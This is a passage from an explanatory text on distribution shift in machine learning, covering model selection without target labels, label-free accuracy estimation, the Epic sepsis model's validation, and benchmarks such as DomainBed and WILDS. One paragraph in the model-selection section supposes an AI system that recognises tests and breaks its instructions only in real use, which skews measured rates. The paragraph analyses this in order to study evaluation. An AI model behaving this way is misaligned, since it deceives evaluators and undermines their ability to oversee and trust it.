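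Good performance under one kind of change is weak evidence of good performance under another. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, separate five things that can change for an agent that learns from rewards for its actions: the starting situation, what the agent observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the world responds, and what earns a reward. In published benchmarks and in their own grid-world experiments, the ranking of methods depended on which of these changed, and no method was best throughout. None of the studies they selected for review tested a change in observations or in the execution of actions, so a general claim of robustness based on those studies would cover changes they had not tested.

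### Choosing a model without target data

Developers usually compare several methods, penalties and stopping times, and each comparison needs labels. In domain generalization there are no target labels, and choosing by source labels favours models that do well on the source, even if they rely on the misleading correlations that a robust method is supposed to ignore. In the earlier example with two age groups, validation on the source selects the model that does much worse in the town where half the patients are old. Idrissi and colleagues ran into the same problem in practice when they chose group DRO's settings by average accuracy.

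A team with several source hospitals can leave out each one in turn and choose the settings that do best on the hospitals left out. This is better because it at least tests transfer to another hospital. But if the team compares 50 settings on five hospitals, Hoeffding's margin for all the settings together is 87 points, compared with 1.9 points for 50 models and 10,000 independent patients. The comparison may still be useful when results are similar across the hospitals, but then the team is assuming they will be similar elsewhere.

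Researchers sometimes use labelled target data to choose a method's settings, which is easy on a benchmark because the labels exist. The method is then scored with the help of information that the problem was supposed to withhold. A hospital that had those labels could also use them for training, so the fair comparison would be with methods that train on them.

A benchmark that researchers reuse for years has a related problem, even if nobody trains on its test cases. Suppose 100 research groups each publish a method, and all the methods have the same average accuracy across hospitals. At the benchmark's one test hospital, each method's accuracy differs from that average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 100 will score about 7.5 points above the average. Adding patients from the test hospital doesn't help, because the winner really is better there,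 but its lead disappears at the next hospital. If later groups build on the winner, their methods will gradually adapt to a hospital that was supposed to be unseen.

An AI system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. Suppose a system breaks its instructions in 5% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of test cases. Testers will then observe a rate of about 0.5%. With 10,000 test cases, Hoeffding's margin is 1.4 percentage points, which appears to rule out the true rate of 5%. More cases of the same kind would shrink the margin without correcting the estimate. Testers who knew the recognition rate could correct for it by dividing 0.5% by 0.1, the fraction of test cases the system doesn't recognise. But they would have to measure the recognition rate and assume that the system treats an unrecognised test exactly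 as it treats real use.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Unlabelled target inputs are often plentiful, so estimating a model's accuracy from them would be very useful. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that this is impossible without assumptions about the shift or the model. Even someone who knows the source distribution and the target's input distribution exactly can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if the assumptions leave a single possible Q(Y|X), the target's distribution of labels given inputs.

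The reason is similar to the argument about flipped labels. A classifier's accuracy is the average, over target inputs, of the probability that its answer is the true label. Suppose two versions of Q(Y|X) both fit the assumptions and the data. Build a classifier that answers, at each input where they differ, with a label that is more probable under the first version than under the second. Its accuracy is higher if the first version is true, but the available data are the same either way, so no estimate can be right in both cases. Conversely, if only one version fits, anyone who knows it can calculate the accuracy of every classifier, and can also find the best one. Estimating accuracy in general is therefore as hard as finding the best predictor. (A particular classifier can be an exception. The coin toss has a risk of 0.5 whether or not the labels have flipped.)

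No single estimation method therefore works for every kind of shift. At the second clinic, where 55% of patients tested positive, the risk of "follow the test" depended on which shift had occurred, so a method that gives the correct answer under one assumption must give the wrong answer under the other. Garg and colleagues note that reweighting by inputs can estimate accuracy under covariate shift, and reweighting by labels can do so under label shift. Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, remark that most assumptions in domain adaptation, including those about λ, are untestable in practice, and that few papers test them even in controlled research, where it might be possible.

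Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence, which uses the confidence a classifier attaches to each prediction. Suppose a model is right on 90% of held-out source cases, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of all held-out source cases. If its confidence is above 0.7 on only 82% of target inputs, the method estimates 82% accuracy on the target.

This works when falling confidence keeps pace with falling accuracy. Garg and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple model with one reliable and one misleading feature, provided that nothing changes except the misleading feature's correlation with the label. If the range of the reliable feature also shrinks, the method can overestimate accuracy. In their experiments, it estimated accuracy better than the alternatives on most datasets and was typically off by a few percentage points. But on images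 from subpopulations absent from training, the better of its two versions was off by about 7 to 18 points on average.

They also tried learning the correction from earlier shifts. They fitted a line relating one competing method's estimates to the true accuracy on labelled targets from familiar subpopulations, then applied it to unfamiliar ones. This cut the method's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, while thresholded confidence had an error of 10.2 without any such fitting. Past shifts helped, but the correction did not transfer completely to a different kind of shift. No method of this type can distinguish a clinic whose labels have flipped from an unchanged one.

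### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model that calculated a sepsis risk score for hospital patients every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so random scoring gives 0.5.

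In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The AUC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64). At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 with sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. About seven out of eight flagged stays did not involve sepsis. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

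Part of this gap came from a change in what the researchers measured, although people often cite it as a failure under distribution shift. Singh, who co-wrote the study, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and its onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded scores from after an intervention. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and Singh said that Epic's analysis used a different definition and was not wrong. A later analysis, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), supports the concern about timing, because the model did no better than chance when it had only the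 data from before patients received tests or treatment.

The differences between hospitals are clearer evidence of shift. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected eleven results for the model, nine from one study and two from Michigan. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Nearly all the individual intervals extended only about 0.01 to either side, and Patel and colleagues attributed 99.7% of the variation to real differences rather than chance. The hospital with the most data, 233,875 admissions, had an AUC of 0.54 with an interval of 0.54 to 0.55, and every other hospital's result fell outside that interval.

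The average AUC across the eleven hospitals was 0.65, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70. The range for a twelfth hospital is wider, about 0.50 to 0.79 if AUCs follow a bell curve across hospitals and the eleven are random draws. Even with data from more than 900,000 patient encounters, the model might be no better than chance at the next hospital, or nearly as good as Epic had reported.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which Epic adjusts to each customer's historical data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, again with intervals of about 0.01 either way. The old model's AUCs on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the new one is an improvement. But the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at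 Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% with Emory's threshold.

Wong and colleagues recommend that each institution validate the model locally. A local test can again measure its sample size in patients, provided the hospital itself does not change, but sepsis is rare, which limits the test's precision. About 4% of the Michigan encounters in the 2026 study involved sepsis, so a test on 2,000 such encounters would include about 80 cases, enough to estimate the share of cases the model catches to within about 11 percentage points.

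## What benchmarks of distribution shift have found

A local test evaluates one model at one hospital. To compare methods more generally, researchers use benchmarks, which are shared collections of datasets divided into environments. They use each method to train a model on some environments, then score it by the model's accuracy on the others. Since 2020, results on several large benchmarks have shown that methods designed for distribution shift do little better than ordinary training, and researchers disagree about why.

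### DomainBed

Researchers used to test new methods for domain generalization with their own choice of datasets, networks and tuning, which made published scores hard to compare. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) ran fourteen methods, including ordinary training, under the same conditions. Their software, DomainBed, covers seven image datasets. Two are artificial: the coloured digits described earlier, and digits rotated by various angles. The other five include PACS, with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and Terra Incognita, with photographs of wild animals from cameras at four locations. Each environment serves in turn as the unseen target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for every method and target and repeated the whole study three times, training a total of 58,000 models.

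They compared three ways of choosing among the settings. Choosing by accuracy on held-out source cases assumes that the target resembles the source. Leaving out one training environment at a time assumes that the environments all come from one meta-distribution. Choosing by accuracy on labelled target cases is not a valid way to benchmark, in their view, so they report those results only for reference. The average accuracies over the seven datasets include:

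| | Held-out source cases | Left-out environments | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of a network's internal features across environments, had the highest average of the fourteen methods under every selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any selection rule, but their table shows CORAL ahead by 1.8 points when models are selected using left-out environments. About two thirds of that lead comes from the coloured digits and Terra Incognita, where CORAL's results varied most between repetitions. They found no statistically significant improvement over ordinary training,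 although a test with three repetitions can easily miss a difference of a point.

Testing conditions mattered more than the choice of method. Switching from held-out source cases to left-out environments lowered ordinary training's score by 3.4 points, and using a larger network raised it by 3.7. The RSC method scored 87.8% on PACS in its own paper but 85.2% in DomainBed, just below ordinary training's 85.5%. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

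The setup of the comparison also partly explains why the methods nearly tied. Many of the methods add a penalty to ordinary training, and the available settings include a penalty close to zero. If the selection rule picks that setting, the method is almost the same as ordinary training.

The coloured digits, where shape alone allows an accuracy of 75%, show how this can happen. With settings chosen on held-out source cases, ordinary training averaged 51.5% and invariant risk minimization (IRM) 52.0%, barely better than guessing. Models that use colour score better on source cases, so this selection rule works against IRM's penalty. IRM had a clear advantage on this dataset, which was designed for it, only when settings were chosen using target labels. Ordinary training then reached 57.8% and IRM 67.7%.

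Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed only that many methods fail to improve much on ordinary training in one setting, and they leave readers to judge how relevant that setting is. They also doubt that some of the datasets are realistic, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few.

### Hospitals, years and tables

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use. The datasets include satellite images, online comments and Camelyon17, where the task is to recognise tumours in tissue slides from five hospitals. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, WILDS showed that large performance gaps remain on natural shifts, even for methods that excel on synthetic ones.

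With a handful of hospitals, chance differences between training runs can also swamp the differences between methods. Suppose a network's accuracy at an unseen hospital has a standard deviation of 6 points between runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. If a team trains each of two equally good methods three times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 4.9 points, so one could easily appear 8 points better. Real spreads can be larger still. On one DomainBed dataset, a feature-matching method called MMD averaged 23.4% with a standard error of 9.5 points over three repetitions, which implies a standard deviation of about 16. (Those repetitions also redrew the settings and the data splits.)

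Results are similar when the data change over time. *Wild-Time* (2022) tested 13 approaches on six tasks from areas such as news, healthcare and facial recognition, splitting the data by date. Performance was much worse on the later data in all six tasks. None of the approaches, which included invariant learning and methods that keep learning as new data arrive, was consistently more robust than ordinary training.

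These benchmarks consist largely of images and text. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that people also use tabular data for important tasks, such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis, but that little research had examined how shift affects these tasks.

Results on images may not carry over to tables because the shifts are probably different. A drawing of a dog is still labelled "dog", so P(Y|X) hardly changes between photographs and sketches. A table usually leaves out things that affect the label. Two people with the same age, education and job title may earn different incomes in two states because wages differ there, and if the table has no column for local wages, P(Y|X) changes from state to state. Designers of image benchmarks may try to exclude such changes. *NICO++* (2023) measures covariate shift and concept shift in several image benchmarks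 and presents its own low concept shift as an advantage. Low concept shift makes sense for testing whether a model recognises familiar objects in new scenes, but success on such a test is little evidence that the model can cope when the right answer for the same input changes.

### Accuracy on the line

Ordinary training might do well because models that perform better on the source usually perform better on the target too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared source and target accuracy across many models and found a strong correlation on variants of two standard image collections, on satellite images and on wildlife photographs. The correlation held across network designs, hyperparameters, amounts of training data and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for the tissue slides in Camelyon17.

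The relation is close to a straight line only after a change of scale. The probit of an accuracy a is Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where a small gain in accuracy can remove most of the remaining errors. The line then has the form

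Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a·Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

Suppose a = 1 and b = −1 for ordinary models. A model with 84.1% accuracy on the source should then have 50% on the target, and one with 97.7% on the source should have 84.1%. Effective robustness is how far a model's target accuracy exceeds the value the line predicts from its source accuracy. If a new method scores 84.1% on the source and 60% on the target, its effective robustness is 10 points. The ordinary model with 97.7% on the source has an effective robustness of zero, but a user should still prefer it because its target accuracy is 84.1%.

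If such a line holds, the model with the best source accuracy is usually a good choice for the target too, but finding the line still requires labelled target data. At the clinic with flipped labels, every rule's target accuracy is 1 minus its source accuracy. On the probit scale this is a perfect line with a slope of −1, so the best model on the source is the worst on the target.

Later studies found real datasets on which target accuracy does not rise linearly with source accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) discusses a large study by Wenzel and colleagues that found this trend on only some datasets. On others, models with nearly equal source accuracy differed widely on the target, so a source test can't help to choose between them. On others still, higher source accuracy brought no improvement on the target, so there is no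 reason to keep raising it.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that mislabelled training data, together with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can also be enough to reverse the line, making source and target accuracy negatively correlated. To fit a wrong label exactly, a network has to use some irrelevant detail of the case. Relying on such details may do little harm while they vary as they did in training, but it can cause many errors once that variation changes.

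### Can a benchmark with a rising line test robustness?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the line reveals a fault in the benchmarks. Many specialised methods try to make a model ignore spurious correlations, which are relations between input and label that hold in the source but may not elsewhere. If using those correlations never lowers a model's accuracy on a benchmark's target, the benchmark can't test whether a method ignores them.

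On the coloured digits, a model that uses colour is right 85% of the time on the source, while one that uses shape is right 75% of the time everywhere. If colour is still right 80% of the time on the target, the colour model is more accurate on both, so target accuracy rises with source accuracy and ordinary training looks robust. The order changes only if colour is right less than 75% of the time on the target. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that, in general, the order changes only if the non-causal correlation reverses or becomes weak enough compared with its noise.

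Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most had a rising line, which they judged made them unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They list a few suitable datasets and recommend building more from natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of what the unsuitable datasets miss. In one collection of chest X-rays, images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well on similar images but miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not been treated yet.

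The argument's logic is sound, but it doesn't show how often harmful reversals happen in practice. A researcher who uses only datasets without a rising line is selecting shifts on which ordinary training is likely to do badly. Such datasets can show whether a method resists a misleading correlation, but a hospital deciding which model to buy also needs to know how likely it is to face that kind of shift.

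In another paper, Salaudeen and a different group of colleagues looked for harmful reversals inside datasets whose overall line rises. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target cases each one got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a given size on which target accuracy falls as source accuracy rises. They used some models to choose the cases and others to measure the correlation, so the result isn't just a fit to the quirks of particular models. The largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower were:

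| Dataset | Target cases | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all target images and −0.60 over the 55,000 selected ones. Accuracy on the remaining 16,433 images must therefore rise enough with source accuracy to outweigh the decline on the selected ones. The correlation stayed strongly positive on randomly chosen subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so OODSelect is finding something other than difficult cases.

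A correlation of −0.60 measures how consistently accuracy falls, but not by how much. If the better models lost only half a point on those 55,000 images, a hospital might hardly notice. The subsets are also hard to describe in advance. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, but the "Pleural Other" category was only modestly more common among the selected images (68%) than among all images (61%). In the preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the rising line is "often" an artefact of combining different kinds of cases. In the published abstract they wrote only that it "can be", which fits the results better, given how small the PACS subset is.

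### Explaining the weak results of specialised methods

The results may be weak because the methods make the wrong assumption about the shift in the benchmark. If so, a method should have an advantage only where its assumption holds. IRM's ten-point lead on the coloured digits, when target labels were used to choose the settings, fits this prediction. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates diversity shift, such as a new style of picture, from correlation shift, where a feature's relation to the label changes. It observes that researchers had long concentrated on datasets dominated by diversity shift. There is no obvious reason why a method designed to drop unstable correlations would help with a new picture style such as sketches.

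But a method may not do well even when its assumption matches the shift. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data. Specialised methods beat ordinary training significantly only when the correlation was extreme. In that case, the ordinarily trained model relied completely on the correlation and did worse than chance once it flipped. The specialised methods still did far worse than a model that ignored the correlation could.

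Another possible reason is a shortage of environments. Most DomainBed datasets have four, which leaves three for training, and the theory of invariant prediction suggests that the number needed can grow with the number of unstable features. If so, specialised methods should improve relative to ordinary training as environments are added, provided the kind of shift stays the same, and the best test would add environments one at a time. A shortage is unlikely to explain the results on coloured digits, where colour is the only unstable feature and two training environments were enough for IRM when its settings were chosen using target labels. It could easily explain results on photographs, because those from different places differ in background, light, camera angle and much else.

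If ordinary training wins because of how benchmarks are designed, it should win even when the other methods work as intended, and the ranking should change on better-designed datasets. The audit of datasets with a rising line supports the first prediction. *Spawrious* (2023) makes the related complaints that a WILDS dataset of satellite images tests on pictures taken several years later but does not reverse the correlations from training, and that Waterbirds contains a spurious correlation but no unseen environment. The clinical study gives only limited support to the second prediction, because a reversed correlation improved the ranking of specialised methods without making them accurate.

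The explanations based on wrong assumptions and on poor benchmark design partly describe the same mismatch. When IRM fails to help on PACS, one can say either that IRM makes the wrong assumption for PACS or that PACS is the wrong test for IRM. Researchers need other methods if the shifts in PACS resemble those that users face, and other benchmarks if they don't.

Most of these experiments start from a network pretrained on a large image collection, which may include pictures much like the target. Methods could then tie because the target isn't new to any of them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the environments in standard benchmarks are not well separated. It also suggests that contamination may explain why CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, scores high on these benchmarks without further training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*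 (2024) proposes training from scratch, or pretraining without labels, and testing on several targets. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* builds large training sets from a web collection, separating natural images from artistic renditions so that the style used for testing is new to the model.

A single accuracy figure can't distinguish between these explanations, so *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes splitting a method's error into components with different causes.

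### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods beat ordinary training in published tables. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average PACS results of 83.8% for ordinary training, 83.5% for CORAL and 81.1% for IRM. The best method, GMoE, averages 87.3%, and the paper's own method averages 86.0%. GMoE is a mixture-of-experts method, which means its network sends each input to some of several specialised parts.

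GMoE's 3.5-point lead over ordinary training on PACS is large, since no method in DomainBed's comparison led by more than 0.8 points. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gained 6.4 points on PACS by using a larger network, so a new network design could account for all of GMoE's lead. On sketches, GMoE scores 76.7%, slightly below ordinary training's 77.1%. Ordinary training's average on PACS is also 1.7 points lower in this table than in DomainBed's, a difference about half the size of GMoE's lead.

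Estimating accuracy without target labels also remains unreliable. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared such methods, including Garg and colleagues' average thresholded confidence. Most ranked performance well under synthetic corruptions, such as added noise, but generally failed on natural shifts. A method that works on artificially blurred images may therefore fail on images from a new hospital.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studies classifiers that use a language model to recognise malicious prompts, and tests them on datasets left out of training. It tried seven standard remedies, including DANN, reweighting and removing features that identify the dataset. These changed performance on the left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, while the gap to be closed for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, was 8.4 points. The tuning was not exhaustive, so better settings may exist.

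The remedy that did worst suggests why the others failed. These methods assume that signs of which dataset a prompt comes from can be separated from signs that it is malicious. In the language models tested, the two overlapped, and removing signs of the dataset also removed some of the signs of malice. For example, if nearly all prompts in one dataset are attacks and nearly all in another are harmless, features that identify the dataset also predict the label, and the training data can't show which of those features will still predict it in a new dataset.
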